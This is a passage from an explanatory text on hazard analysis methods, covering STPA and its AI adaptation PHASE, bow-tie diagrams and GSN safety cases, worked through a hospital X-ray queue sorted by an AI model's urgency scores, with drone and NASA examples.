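Stefanakos and colleagues found something similar with their mammography robot. Many of the hazards came from people acting too early or misreading what the robot was doing, and few came from broken parts. They responded with requirements that limit what the robot can do, so that safety depends less on patients and staff getting the timing right.

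### Adapting STPA to AI: PHASE

Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text. The work grew into a set of guidelines called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, first published in October 2024 and have since revised. They developed it through three case studies:

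- A linear regression model in the Netherlands estimates the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. A doctor makes the final decision.
- A reinforcement learning system in Canada, which learns by trial and error, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. No human approves each dose.
- Transformer-based generative models turn text into pictures, which artists use to plan videos.

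The four steps worked for all three, but each needed some adjustment. In the first step under PHASE, analysts consider social harms, such as lost privacy or diversity, alongside injuries and poor performance. They also draw boundaries around activities such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, because developers can control those activities but have little direct control over what a model learns.

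PHASE allows an AI component to change roles in the control structure. Rismani and colleagues drew the sepsis warning system twice, below the doctor if the doctor may ignore its alarms and above the doctor if the hospital requires a response. The third step needed the least change, though whether a command was unsafe often depended more on the social setting than on exact timing. For the last step, PHASE adds scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the AI can do, but the safeguards are not adapted to match.

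Some of PHASE is less new than it sounds. Leveson and Thomas already let analysts include any loss that a stakeholder cannot accept, and their list of causes already includes decision rules that become inadequate as things change. PHASE is still a useful reminder, because people trained on examples such as aircraft brakes may not think of privacy or retraining. Its most valuable addition is the idea of changing roles, since a hospital can issue a memo that turns a system's advice into a command without changing the software.

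Rismani and colleagues list four benefits: analysts can find hazards that involve several parts of a system, take social causes into account, trace a harm to whoever could have prevented it, and update the analysis as the system changes. In their best example, which is close to the X-ray scenario, a doctor takes the lack of an alarm to mean that a baby is at low risk, and so treats the baby too late. Someone auditing only the model could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this danger.

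The evidence for these benefits is thin because the people who designed PHASE also carried out the case studies and judged the results. The lead author did most of the analysis, and co-authors and subject experts checked it. Doctors were not yet using the sepsis model in their decisions, so the scenarios about them are predictions. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values, and that a diagram of commands and feedback poorly represents people making decisions together.

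Others have since used STPA to study how people could lose control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that every AI in a system could work exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

### When the controller is a neural network

Analysts can read a brake unit's rules to work out what it would do if the wheel speed read zero, but a neural network that flies a drone has no such rules to read. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced part of the analysis with tests. They kept STPA's first step, but instead of drawing a control structure they divided the drone's mission into phases (take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing). They then looked for loss scenarios by running simulated flights under increasingly difficult conditions.

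The drone got past a single tree in every flight without wind. Its success rate fell to 95% in a light wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The flight paths suggested that the main cause of the failures was steering too weakly or too strongly, which is one of the unsafe control actions on the team's list.

In the flights without wind, the drone always got past the tree, but it sometimes came closer than the permitted 0.25 metres. In STPA terms, the hazard occurred without a loss, so a developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed it.

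Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those in its training, including winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. This conclusion seems too generous, because the drone failed in 5% of flights at that wind speed and broke its distance limit in still air. They changed the training to include more wind and to penalise flying too close, but left the results for a later paper. They also warned that their tests can miss rare cases and that a simulation may not match real flight.

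### Weaknesses and replies

STPA produces a lot of material. In the PHASE case study on image generation, the analysis of data preparation produced 22 unsafe control actions while covering only four of the six control actions in the diagram. The guidelines suggest that each unsafe control action usually has at least two to five scenarios, which would mean at least 44 to 110 scenarios for one part of one product. The analysis took a more modest 10 to 12 hours for each part.

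The usual way to limit the effort is to start small. Rismani and colleagues recommend three or four controllers and four or five control actions for a first round. Scenarios also overlap. In the insulin study, seven of them covered many of the 17 unsafe control actions found in the first part. Another option is to give participants only part of the task. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms in the public sector, researchers asked participants only to map the control structure, then used the maps in a full analysis. This makes it easier to take part, but people who know the daily routine are the most likely to know why someone would skip a step, so they should at least review the scenarios.

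Starting small can leave the control structure too coarse. In the X-ray queue, a single box marked "radiologists" combines the evening and morning shifts, which hides the missing feedback between them. Leveson and Thomas say that the first drawing is only a beginning, and that analysts should add detail as they go and check the responsibilities for gaps and conflicts. They also say that confusing a command with feedback rarely matters, because the search for scenarios will find the same problem. That search is less likely to reveal that a controller has been left out altogether. A practical rule is to split a box whenever the people inside it have different information.

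A control structure, however detailed, does not usually show which parts are physically close together or how a fire might spread between them, so analysts need another method to find hazards of this kind. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses STPA in designing an AI aid for operators who face hydrogen leaks, and treats STPA as a complement to traditional techniques.

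Some teams stop before writing the scenarios. They take their table of unsafe control actions and reverse each one to get something that looks like a requirement. In the X-ray queue, they would end up telling radiologists not to stop too soon. Other teams list single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power". Leveson and Thomas call this the most common mistake in the last step and warn that it turns STPA back into FMEA and hides how causes combine. They recommend writing each scenario as a connected account and continuing to ask why. For example, "the radiologist trusted the tool" is incomplete without the reasons the trust seemed reasonable and nothing corrected it.

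STPA does not rank its results by likelihood, which is the most serious objection to it for anyone with a limited budget. Leveson and Thomas designed it that way. They argue that nobody can know the probability of a hazard before the design exists, or even afterward if the system depends heavily on software. They have also seen people on real projects dismiss reasonable scenarios as extremely unlikely. They suggest ranking results by how serious the resulting losses could be.

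They are right to distrust early guesses, but ranking by loss does not help the hospital, because every scenario in the X-ray queue leads to the same loss. It would do better to follow Senczyszyn and colleagues, who used STPA to decide what to test and then measured how often things went wrong. The hospital could run the model on last year's images without showing anyone the scores, and count how many urgent images would have been at the bottom of the list at the end of each shift. This would measure how often the model puts urgent images there, but not how often radiologists would fail to read them in time.

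## Building and checking a bow-tie diagram

The SHARD and STPA analyses gave the hospital a list of possible controls, such as a maximum wait for every image and a handover at the end of each shift. The hospital still doesn't know how many of them could stop a badly scored image from harming a patient, or whether they might all fail together. A bow tie helps by showing the controls on one page, in the order they would act.

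### From hazard to barriers

Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, recommend building the diagram in a workshop that includes people who operate and maintain the system. They sat on the committee behind the CCPS and EI handbook, whose members found that they had all been using the standard terms slightly differently. They suggest starting with sticky notes on a large sheet of paper, because the team will move things around, and working in this order:

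1. Name the hazard (the normal activity), including its scale and place. "Storing 50 tons of LPG" is more useful than "LPG".
2. Name the top event. Control is gone at this moment, but there is still time to prevent or limit the harm.
3. List the consequences, assuming that nothing limits them. Teams do this before listing threats because it helps them judge the size of the event.
4. List the threats. Each one must be specific, and enough on its own to cause the top event if there were no barriers.
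5. Place the barriers. Prevention barriers go between a threat and the top event, and mitigation barriers go between the top event and a consequence.
6. Add the degradation factors that could weaken each barrier, and the controls on those factors.
7. Record who is responsible for each barrier, how strong its design is and what condition it is in now.

A failed barrier does not count as a threat. If a car's brakes fail while it is parked in a garage, nobody loses control of it. Driving fast is the threat, and the brakes are a barrier against it.

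"Human error" is also a poor choice of threat. *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an overfilled petrol tank, like the one behind the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. It is better to give the threat as the physical event, more petrol flowing in than the tank has room for, than as the vaguer "operator error". The operator is then part of a barrier, as the person who responds to the high-level alarm, and a wrong response is a degradation factor on that barrier. When someone proposes human error as a threat, CCPS and EI advise asking which barrier the error would defeat.

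Degradation controls can also fail. A team can study this by drawing a second bow tie whose top event is the failure of one barrier in the first. Manton and colleagues think one extra level is usually enough, since each further level adds less.

In a bow-tie diagram, any one threat can cause the top event, but only if every barrier on its line fails. CCPS and EI compare this layout to a fault tree with the logic symbols hidden. They also point out that a bow tie leaves out conditions nobody controls, such as wind direction, even though these can affect how bad an accident becomes.

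### What counts as a barrier

Without rules for barriers, people put everything they can think of on the diagram. CCPS and EI reproduce a drilling contractor's bow tie with 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers. A manager who sees 52 barriers may conclude that an accident is impossible.

By the definition that CCPS and Energy Institute give, a barrier "on its own can prevent a threat developing into a top event" or can limit the consequences afterwards. It must pass three tests:

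- **Effective.** A prevention barrier must be capable of stopping the threat completely. A mitigation barrier may only reduce the harm, like a water curtain that catches some of the gas from an ammonia leak.
- **Independent.** No significant common cause may weaken two or more barriers on the same line. Manton and colleagues add that a barrier must also be independent of the threat it is there to stop.
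- **Auditable.** Someone must be able to check that the barrier works, against a stated standard of performance.

An active barrier must be able to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. A shut-off valve cannot do all this alone, so the barrier is the valve together with a pressure sensor and the controller that closes it. A blast wall needs no sensor or controller because it works just by being there. Teams that apply the rules usually end up with one to five barriers for each threat.

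Training does not meet the effectiveness criterion. A trained radiologist may notice an urgent image, but the training itself does not examine images or move them up the list. Its effect is also hard to audit, because attendance records are weak evidence of whether someone will spot a wrong score during a night shift. Testing has a similar limitation. It might lead the hospital to reject a bad model, but a test carried out last year cannot detect a wrong score on this morning's image.

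Training and testing belong lower on the diagram, as degradation controls that keep the barriers working, but they still matter a great deal. At Buncefield, the tank had a switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. According to Manton and colleagues, staff had taken it out of service for maintenance a few months earlier and not put it back correctly. A proper test would have revealed this.

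Few controls in healthcare pass such strict tests. The Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis*, a guide for Britain's National Health Service, lists six questions that McLeod and Bowie devised for judging a barrier. One is whether the barrier could prevent the harm if every other barrier failed. McLeod and Bowie accept that many useful controls could not do this, and call them "safeguards". The guide also mentions a study in which Mullins and colleagues examined 12 radiotherapy incidents and found that none of the clinic's individual checks would have caught errors as reliably as expected.

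Relaxing the rules for this reason would be a mistake, because a line with no true barriers is an important finding, and a team that counts safeguards as barriers to fill the gap will hide it. The guide itself is too generous when it gives checklists as an example of a barrier that works just by being present, since a checklist does nothing until somebody uses it.

### The X-ray queue as a bow tie

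Suppose the hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 5,000 are urgent. It sets a safe time of two hours, within which a radiologist must read an urgent image. The hazard is keeping these images in a queue that software sorts by a model's urgency score. The top event is "urgent image still unread after the safe time".

The table shows the left side of the diagram. Radiographers are the staff who take the X-rays.

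| Threat | Prevention barrier | Degradation factor | Degradation control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives an urgent image a low score | A second model re-reads low-scoring images, software moves any it rates urgent to the top, and a radiologist reads them | Second model learned from the same data as the first | Train it on other hospitals' images |
| Model gives an urgent image a low score | A radiographer looks through the remaining low-scoring images every hour and phones a radiologist about any that look urgent | Radiographer trusts the scores and looks too quickly | Hide the scores during this sweep |
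| Image gets no score | Software detects the gap and moves the image to the top for a radiologist to read | A long outage fills the top of the list | Use a separate procedure for outages |
| Urgent images arrive faster than radiologists can read them | Software counts high-scoring images that are waiting and calls in another radiologist | The radiologist on call is busy elsewhere | Keep a second person on call |
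| No radiologist is on duty | Software sends new images to an outside reading service | The network link is down | Test the link before each night shift |

The two barriers against a low score are not independent, because both need a radiologist to read the image. If the hospital had no outside reading service, an empty reading room at night would be a threat and would also defeat both barriers. A common cause like this is easy to miss because the diagram has a separate line for each threat. One way to find common causes is to list the people, power supplies, networks and data sources that each barrier needs and look for repeats.

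On the right side, a patient on a ward may get worse before being treated, or a patient who has gone home may collapse. An alarm for overdue urgent images would be a poor mitigation barrier because the software cannot distinguish the urgent images from the others with low scores. The alarm would have to sound for every image older than two hours, and staff would soon ignore it.

A maximum wait of eight hours would be more practical. After eight hours, the software would move the image to the top of the queue, whatever its score, and a radiologist would read it and phone the ward or the patient. This would be too late for some patients, but a mitigation barrier only has to reduce the harm. For patients on a ward, regular checks by nurses are another barrier, which does not depend on the queue because a doctor can treat someone who is getting worse without waiting for the report.

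### Multiplying the misses

As in the STPA example, the first model gives a low score to 2% of urgent images, or 100 a year. This example assumes that all 100 would wait too long if nobody intervened. The second model misses 10% of those it re-reads, which leaves 10. The radiographers' sweep misses 10% of those, so 1 urgent image a year still waits too long.

This calculation is valid only if the second model catches the first model's mistakes at the same rate as it catches other urgent images. If both models learned from the same data, they probably make mistakes on many of the same images. Suppose that the second model misses half of the 100. The sweep then receives 50 images and misses 5 of them, so 5 patients a year are at risk instead of 1, although the bow tie looks the same. To get back to 1 a year, the radiographers would have to cut their miss rate from 10% to 2%.

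An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the problem. The table below shows how many urgent images the second model would miss if the hospital tested it on all 5,000.

| Urgent images in the test | Missed if trained on different data | Missed if trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that the first model scored too low | 10 | 50 |
| 4,900 that the first model scored correctly | 490 | 450 |
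| All 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 500 (10%) |

A supplier could honestly advertise a 10% miss rate in both cases. The hospital needs to know the miss rate on the images that the first model got wrong, because the second model matters only for those. It can find these images by comparing old scores with radiologists' reports. Even 20 of them would probably be enough to tell the two models apart, since one would miss about 2 and the other about 10.

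A miss rate also means something different for a model than for a valve. A valve that sticks one time in ten may open at the next attempt, but a model usually gives the same image much the same score each time, so running it again achieves little. For the kinds of image it always gets wrong, the model gives the hospital no barrier.

Different training data would help, but it would not remove every common cause. An underexposed image could mislead both models, and so could a software update that changed how the scanner's images look. Two suppliers may also have trained their models on the same public collection of X-rays without the hospital knowing. A third model could have the same weaknesses, which would make it less useful than its test results suggested.

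Adding a different kind of barrier usually helps more than adding another of the same kind. For example, a radiographer can see that an image is too dark and retake it. CCPS and Energy Institute recommend labelling each barrier by type, such as hardware, human or a mixture, so that readers can see when a line in the diagram relies on only one type. For an AI barrier, the label should also include the model's supplier, its training data and any other models it is based on.

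Barriers in chemical plants can also fail from a common cause. CCPS and EI mention underfunding and delayed maintenance, either of which can weaken many barriers at once. The hospital could weaken its barriers in the same way by cutting the budget that pays for both the radiographers' sweep and the checks on the second model.

### Checking barriers in use

Barriers get weaker over time, so someone has to keep the diagram up to date. CCPS and EI suggest colouring each barrier green if it works as intended, yellow if it works only partly, red if it is missing or unavailable, and white if nobody has current information about it. The hospital should colour the second model white until it has tested that model on the first model's mistakes, even if the second model's overall accuracy is high.

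Some companies have tried giving barriers numerical scores but stopped because the scoring systems became complicated and people could adjust the scores to get the answer they wanted. This is a good reason to avoid inventing a score such as 7 out of 10 for "staff vigilance", but the hospital can still use miss rates that it can measure.

At regular reviews, the team should ask whether the threats have changed, what condition the barriers are in and whether it is safe to carry on. If a flu outbreak doubles the number of X-rays, for example, the hourly sweep may take more than an hour. The team then decides what to do immediately and which repairs should come first.

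Adding another barrier is often unwise. If the existing barriers have decayed because nobody maintains them, Manton and colleagues expect a new one to decay too. Live displays of barrier condition also have limits. A display could show that the second model is running, but not that the model has started to miss collapsed lungs.

### Where the threats come from

A bow tie has no procedure for finding threats, so they have to come from elsewhere. Manton and colleagues tell teams to brainstorm them or take them from earlier HAZOP studies, and the UK Ministry of Defence notes that analysts usually use a fault tree to identify the events leading to the top event.

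The X-ray bow tie relies heavily on the earlier work. SHARD identified the low and missing scores, and STPA identified the lack of a radiologist at night.

Brainstorming can also produce too many risks. The Health Economics Unit describes a Dutch study of hospital prescribing, by Wierenga and colleagues, in which teams began with so many medication risks that they struggled to choose barriers. The method became much easier to apply when they studied a few risks in depth.

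Important threats can get lost when a team copies them from another analysis, as CCPS and EI acknowledge. To guard against this, the team can number every hazardous row of the SHARD table and every STPA loss scenario, then write next to each number where the item appears in the bow tie or why they left it out.

### Leveson's objection to linear causality

In her 2019 paper *Shortcomings of the Bow Tie and Other Safety Tools Based on Linear Causality*, Leveson's main complaint is that bow ties are based on linear causality. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, a talk that cites the paper, she groups bow ties with falling dominoes and slices of Swiss cheese. She regards all three as pictures of the same chain of events, which makes safety seem a matter of breaking the chain.

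Leveson's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after flight-control software pushed their noses down. Boeing's chief executive said that accidents always involve a chain of events and that a software fix could break this one. Leveson agreed that the software needed fixing but asked why the events had occurred. She wondered about competition from Airbus, the American regulator's resources and Boeing's growing freedom to certify its own work, but said she was speculating because the accident reports were not yet available. Influences like these affect many parts of a design at once, so they can't be placed at a single point in a chain of events.

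Part of the objection is too strong, because a bow tie does not require each event to be both necessary and sufficient for the next, which is how the talk describes a chain of events. The threats in a bow tie are alternatives, so none of them is necessary, and each is sufficient only when the barriers fail. Leveson has since written that bow ties look only at failures, whereas HAZOP also considers deviations. That is a fair description of many bow ties, but a bow tie can also include a threat that involves no failure, such as too many urgent images arriving at once.

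The automatic system that trapped the gas at Moerdijk was working as intended, so a colour-coded bow tie would have shown it in green. A team could add "outlet closes while gas is building up" as a threat on another line, but only if they had already realised that a protective device could do harm.

Barriers can also affect one another. Before the hospital buys its second model, radiographers find about two urgent images a week among the low-scoring ones. If the new model catches 90% of these, fewer than one a month will be left for the radiographers to find, among thousands of non-urgent images. They may reasonably conclude that the sweep is a waste of time and start to rush it.

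This could leave patients worse off. Without the second model, a sweep that misses 10% of the 100 images lets 10 through. Suppose the second model shares the first one's weaknesses and misses 50, and the radiographers, who trust it, miss 40% of those 50. Then 20 get through. Adding the barrier would double the number of patients at risk, even though the bow tie would show two barriers instead of one.

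### Replies to the objection

Defenders of bow ties reply that simplicity is the purpose of the method. Operators, technicians and managers rarely have time for hundreds of pages of HAZOP results, and Manton and colleagues argue that they need a short, visual account of what could go wrong and what they must keep working. Slater and Hill's *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) puts ease of use first among the reasons for the method's popularity. This is a good defence of a diagram that summarises a fuller analysis, but a poor one if the diagram is the only analysis, because its readers cannot know what it leaves out.

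CCPS and EI reply that teams can base a bow tie on a STAMP analysis. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* likewise describes the diagram as a summary of the controls an organisation relies on, whatever the mechanisms behind the threats.

Taking threats from STPA works well for single causes but less well for a loop. The team should list "radiographers trust the second model" as a degradation factor under the sweep, but the diagram would not show that one barrier was weakening the other. A manager might therefore respond by buying a better second model, which would give the radiographers even fewer urgent images to find.

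Slater and Hill try to change the diagram itself. They treat each barrier as a function, something that people or machines have to do, and connect the functions using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Each function has an input and an output, and may also need resources, a time limit, some form of control and conditions that must already hold. One function's output can provide another's input or any of these other needs, so the diagram becomes a network in which barriers can help or hinder each other.

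Redrawing the Buncefield bow tie as a network showed that control of the filling depended on an operator watching the tank's level, supported by a series of alarms. If the operator ignored the early alarms and the last one did not sound, nobody would detect the overflow in time, unless the last alarm was wired to stop the pump. A similar network for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster showed how much the driller relied on other teams for cement, drilling mud and data, without necessarily controlling their work.

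Investigators had already explained both accidents, so the examples show that the network can represent such interactions, but not that a team would find them beforehand. A strict check of independence might have revealed the Buncefield weakness on an ordinary bow tie. Slater and Hill also want to attach probabilities to the functions and calculate the whole system's risk, but they do not compare any predictions with a working plant's record. They admit that combining the methods is difficult, and they expect specialists to use the network and managers to get a simpler summary.

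The hospital could use the idea without building a full model. It could draw an arrow on the ordinary bow tie from the second model to the sweep and label it "fewer urgent images to find". It could then mix a few old urgent images into each sweep, marked so that they never reach a patient's record. Radiographers would regularly have urgent images to find, and the hospital would learn how many they miss.

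## Whether a bow tie is a safety argument

If the hospital's managers ask why they should believe the X-ray queue is safe enough to switch on, the team could show them the bow tie. Whether that would answer their question depends on what kind of document a bow tie is, and safety organisations disagree about this.

### Hazard analysis, review of controls or safety argument

Some organisations treat the bow tie as a way to find hazards. *Hazard Identification*, a page advertising the services of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory to companies, lists bow-tie analysis next to HAZOP as a hazard identification technique, without giving a reason. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* lists five hazard identification techniques, including HAZOP and FMEA, but not the bow tie. People in a bow-tie workshop may well find a new threat, but they find it themselves, because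 the diagram has no search procedure.

CCPS and EI treat the bow tie as a review of controls, and so do most process-safety engineers who follow their handbook. This fits how people build the diagram, since nearly all the handbook's rules are about barriers.

Others see the bow tie as a view of the safety argument itself. The Ministry of Defence's *ASEMS Toolkit* describes it as a technique that the oil and gas industry first developed for writing safety cases, though this history is doubtful, since ICI's chemical engineers were teaching bow ties in the 1970s. Denney, Pai and Whiteside, in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, also treat a bow tie as an implicit argument that an operation is safe because independent layers of protection stand between each known cause and the harm. If they are right, it should be possible to write that argument out in full.

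### Writing the argument out

The core version of GSN has symbols for claims, strategies, context, evidence, assumptions and justifications. Clothier, Denney and Pai give a small example about a drone's battery in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*. The main claim is that the battery tolerates failures acceptably, and one strategy is to go through its known failure modes. An analysis supports the claim about short circuits. The claim about overheating has no evidence yet, so it carries a small diamond, which lets a reviewer see at once that this part of the argument is unfinished.

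A bow tie converts into GSN fairly easily. The table does this for the X-ray queue.

| In the bow tie | In GSN | For the X-ray queue |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Context | Images wait in a queue that software sorts by a model's urgency score |
| Top event | Main claim | Urgent images very rarely stay unread for more than two hours |
| Threats | Strategy of dealing with each threat in turn, with a claim for each | Low scores leave no more than 1 urgent image a year unread for too long |
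| Prevention barrier | Sub-claim that needs evidence | The second model misses no more than 10% of urgent images |
| Degradation factor and its control | Lower claim about the barrier | Hiding the scores keeps radiographers from trusting them during the sweep |
| Consequence and mitigation barriers | Separate claim about what happens after the top event | Nurses' checks find most ward patients who get worse while waiting |

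Converting a bow tie into a safety argument is useful in itself because it replaces labels with claims that could be false and so have to be tested. For example, the label "Second model" might become "The second model misses no more than 10% of urgent images."

However, the logic changes between a bow tie and GSN. In a bow tie, a threat causes the top event only if every barrier on its line fails. In GSN, readers normally assume that the claims below a strategy are together enough to support the claim above it. For the low scores, the hospital would have one sub-claim that the second model misses no more than 10% of urgent images, and another that the radiographers' sweep misses no more than 10%. If both models learned from the same data, both sub-claims can be true while 5 urgent images a year still wait too long, as in the earlier calculation. The claim of no more than 1 a year would then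 be false.

The argument also needs the claim that the second model performs as well on the first model's mistakes as on other urgent images, but nothing in the bow tie would prompt anyone to state that claim.

### What the diagram leaves out

Every branch of the converted argument ends in a diamond, because a bow tie contains no evidence. The hospital could fill some of these gaps with test results. Other gaps concern matters the diagram omits.

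Dealing with each threat in turn is a sound strategy only if the list of threats is complete. The X-ray bow tie has four threats, and a manager cannot tell from the diagram whether there are others the team did not have time to think of. Clothier and colleagues call this question "coverage" and raise it for hazards and consequences as well as threats. To answer it, the hospital would need to cite its SHARD table and STPA scenarios, say who took part in the analyses, and explain why it left some findings out of the bow tie.

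A claim that a barrier works also needs more than one kind of evidence. Clothier and colleagues distinguish a control's reliability (whether it works when called on) from its availability (whether it is ready for use). A control can be unavailable without having failed. The radiographers' sweep, for example, might always be accurate when it is done but not be done at night. Their list also includes whether a control can produce an undetected error, what happens when it fails, and whether someone can check that it is working.

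They are less convincing when they suggest reading evidence off the diagram. They write that people can observe independence in a bow tie when its controls share no parts or degradation factors. But a shared weakness may be missing from the diagram because nobody looked for it. A careless team would draw the two X-ray models as separate barriers and never mention their training data.

Drone regulators have tried to separate the strength of a barrier from the proof of it. An international group of aviation authorities publishes guidance called Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), and its first version was based on a generic bow tie. Denney and colleagues explain that operators had to rate each barrier for "integrity", the safety it adds, and "assurance", the proof that it adds that safety. The two ratings were combined into one for robustness, so weak proof lowered the rating of a strong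 barrier. The hospital could write both ratings on each barrier, but it would still have to keep the proof somewhere else.

A bow tie also shows little of the context and assumptions behind it. The hospital assumes that two hours is a safe wait, that all the images come from its own scanners and that radiologists may open any image out of turn. GSN has symbols for these assumptions and links them to the claims that depend on them, so if the hospital bought a new scanner, the team could see which claims to check again.

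Converting the bow tie to GSN does not provide a way to record doubts, because core GSN has no symbol for an objection either. For example, a radiologist might have said that two hours was far too long for a patient with a collapsed lung, but the team kept the limit. The written safety case should record the objection and the team's answer. Otherwise the next reviewer will have to find the problem again and may miss it.

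Finally, somebody has to justify the remaining risk. Even if the hospital could show that only 1 urgent image a year would wait too long, it would still have to explain why 1 is acceptable. It would need to know how many wait too long today, without the model, and what it would cost to reduce the risk further. Clothier and colleagues note that meeting a numerical target may not be enough, because some regulators also expect engineers to prefer certain kinds of control over others.

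Numbers can make this step look more rigorous than it is. SORA gives each drone operation a ground risk class, where 1 is the lowest risk, and lets operators subtract points for barriers. An operation in class 7 with barriers worth 2 points and 1 point drops to class 4. Denney and colleagues object that the classes are only ranks. Class 7 is riskier than class 6, but nobody has established by how much, so the subtraction has no clear meaning.

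### NASA's linked bow ties

NASA made the most thorough attempt to get more of a safety argument out of bow ties. The agency was developing a traffic management system for low-flying drones and wanted to test it with several small drones at once, some beyond their pilots' sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed such flights only if the operator justified them in a safety case.

The drones would fly no higher than 700 feet over a thinly populated part of California's Central Valley. Clothier and colleagues describe the dangers from small airports nearby, farm aircraft flying low across the area, and aircraft that might not carry a working transponder, which helps air traffic controllers see them.

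This required many overlapping bow ties. The same event could appear in two diagrams with a different role in each, as in this example from Denney and colleagues.

| Event | Bow tie about intruding aircraft | Bow tie about lost separation |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed aircraft enters the drones' airspace | Top event | Threat |
| A drone and the aircraft are no longer safely apart | Consequence | Top event |
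| They collide | Beyond the edge of the diagram | Consequence |

Both diagrams show the barriers between the first two events, so those barriers have to match. Engineers usually draw each bow tie separately, so a change to one can easily leave the other out of date. The procedures that crews follow in flight can go out of date in the same way.

Denney and colleagues treat each bow tie as a view of one larger model, which they call a safety architecture. The model has a shared list of every event, control and barrier, and a network for each hazard in which arrows run from causes, through controls, to effects. Each network is a labelled directed acyclic graph, so no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. The networks for different hazards must be consistent with one another. To get a bow tie, an engineer chooses any event as the top event and extracts what is connected to it,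 as far as the nearest events on either side.

These definitions are exact enough to count as a formal semantics, so a program can work with them. The NASA team built them into AdvoCATE (Assurance Case Automation Toolset), a program for preparing safety cases. When an engineer adds or removes a barrier in one bow tie, the underlying network changes too, which keeps the other diagrams consistent.

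AdvoCATE can also check the diagram's structure for mistakes. One check looks for two events with no barrier between them. In the drone case, the team split the loss of safe separation into an early stage with time to react and a near collision, and the program warned that there were no controls between the two. Another check looks for a control that appears twice on the same path. If a radar that fails 1 time in 100 appears both before and after the top event, multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 10,000, but a radar that has already failed before the event provides no protection after it.

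One model can provide different views for different readers. One view shows everything a single barrier protects against across all the diagrams, which helps the people who build or run that barrier. Another gathers all the hazards, threats and consequences connected with one event. A third is a table of the barriers each crew member is responsible for. In the hospital, a table like this could give radiographers one list of their duties, even if they were spread over ten bow ties.

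The program calculates risk from the whole network. The probability of a path is the chance that its first threat occurs and every barrier along the path fails. When two paths lead to the same event, the program adds their probabilities and subtracts the chance that both happen, to avoid counting that case twice. An aircraft could enter the drones' airspace under either of two hazards, so an engineer who looked at only one bow tie could underestimate the total risk.

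These checks cannot show whether the model is true. AdvoCATE would detect that one X-ray model appears twice on a path, but not that two models with different names were trained on the same data. The ban on circular paths is also a limitation, because a network without loops cannot represent the feedback between the second model and the radiographers' sweep. Leveson's objection to linear causality therefore applies to the linked diagrams as well as to single ones.

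### Why NASA still wrote arguments

The safety case for the drone flights combined bow ties with structured arguments in GSN. Clothier and colleagues had found little published guidance on using bow ties to show that a risk was acceptably low. Bow ties are mainly qualitative, and a simple calculation based on one gives uncertain results. The calculation also depends heavily on the barriers being independent, which it cannot establish.

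The team therefore had to argue separately that the barriers were independent. One barrier was surveillance, which detects approaching aircraft, and another was the manoeuvre that moves the drones out of the way. The team gave four arguments that these two would not fail together, including that it had dealt with common causes of failure, that engineers had built the barriers differently, and that the barriers used different data. The hospital could take the same approach with its two models, but would probably struggle to show that they use different data.

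Clothier and colleagues later arranged such arguments in five tiers, which fit the parts of a bow tie closely:

1. The operation as a whole is acceptably safe, with every hazard and consequence covered.
2. The risks from each hazard, or of each consequence, are acceptable.
3. The barriers on each route from a threat to a consequence are enough, and are independent.
4. Each barrier does its job.
5. Each control within a barrier works and can be checked.

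A complete argument that followed this plan would be enormous, so they suggest concentrating on the weak points, such as a risk that depends on a single barrier or a calculation that assumes independence. They also think written arguments may be less appropriate where there is enough data to measure a control's reliability directly. This seems sensible for the hospital, which can count the urgent images its second model misses but would have to argue that its radiologists will keep checking the low-scoring ones.

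The FAA's interests matched this division of labour. According to Denney and colleagues, its reviewers wanted to see how all the barriers worked together and how much they reduced the risk. They sometimes asked for details of particular barriers, such as the radar. The bow ties and the risk calculation gave the overall picture, and the structured arguments covered the critical barriers, for which the FAA had asked for more assurance.

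The FAA approved the flights. As far as Denney and colleagues know, they were the first of their kind approved in the United States. The flights involved several small drones flying beyond their pilots' sight, over populated land, in airspace that other aircraft could use. Denney and colleagues say the views and the risk analysis played an important part in the approval. But they also built the tool, and nobody submitted the same case without it for comparison.

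The FAA approved particular flights in a particular place, based on the whole safety case. It did not rule that a bow tie is a sufficient argument, and it did not assess the five tiers, which the team developed afterwards. NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022) still keeps the parts of a safety case separate, describing one dashboard for the safety architecture and others for hazards, requirements, arguments and evidence.

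### What reviewers ask for in England's health service

The X-ray queue would have to satisfy different reviewers. In England, the supplier of the queue software would follow DCB0129, the clinical risk management standard for manufacturers of health IT, and the hospital would follow DCB0160, the equivalent for organisations that use it. The supplier and the hospital each need a clinical safety officer, an experienced clinician who leads the risk management, and each must produce a hazard log and a clinical safety case report.

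NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks suppliers for both documents and a risk management plan. The hazard log must track each hazard from discovery through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers so reviewers can see what changed. A bow tie shows the controls at one moment, so it could not replace the log.

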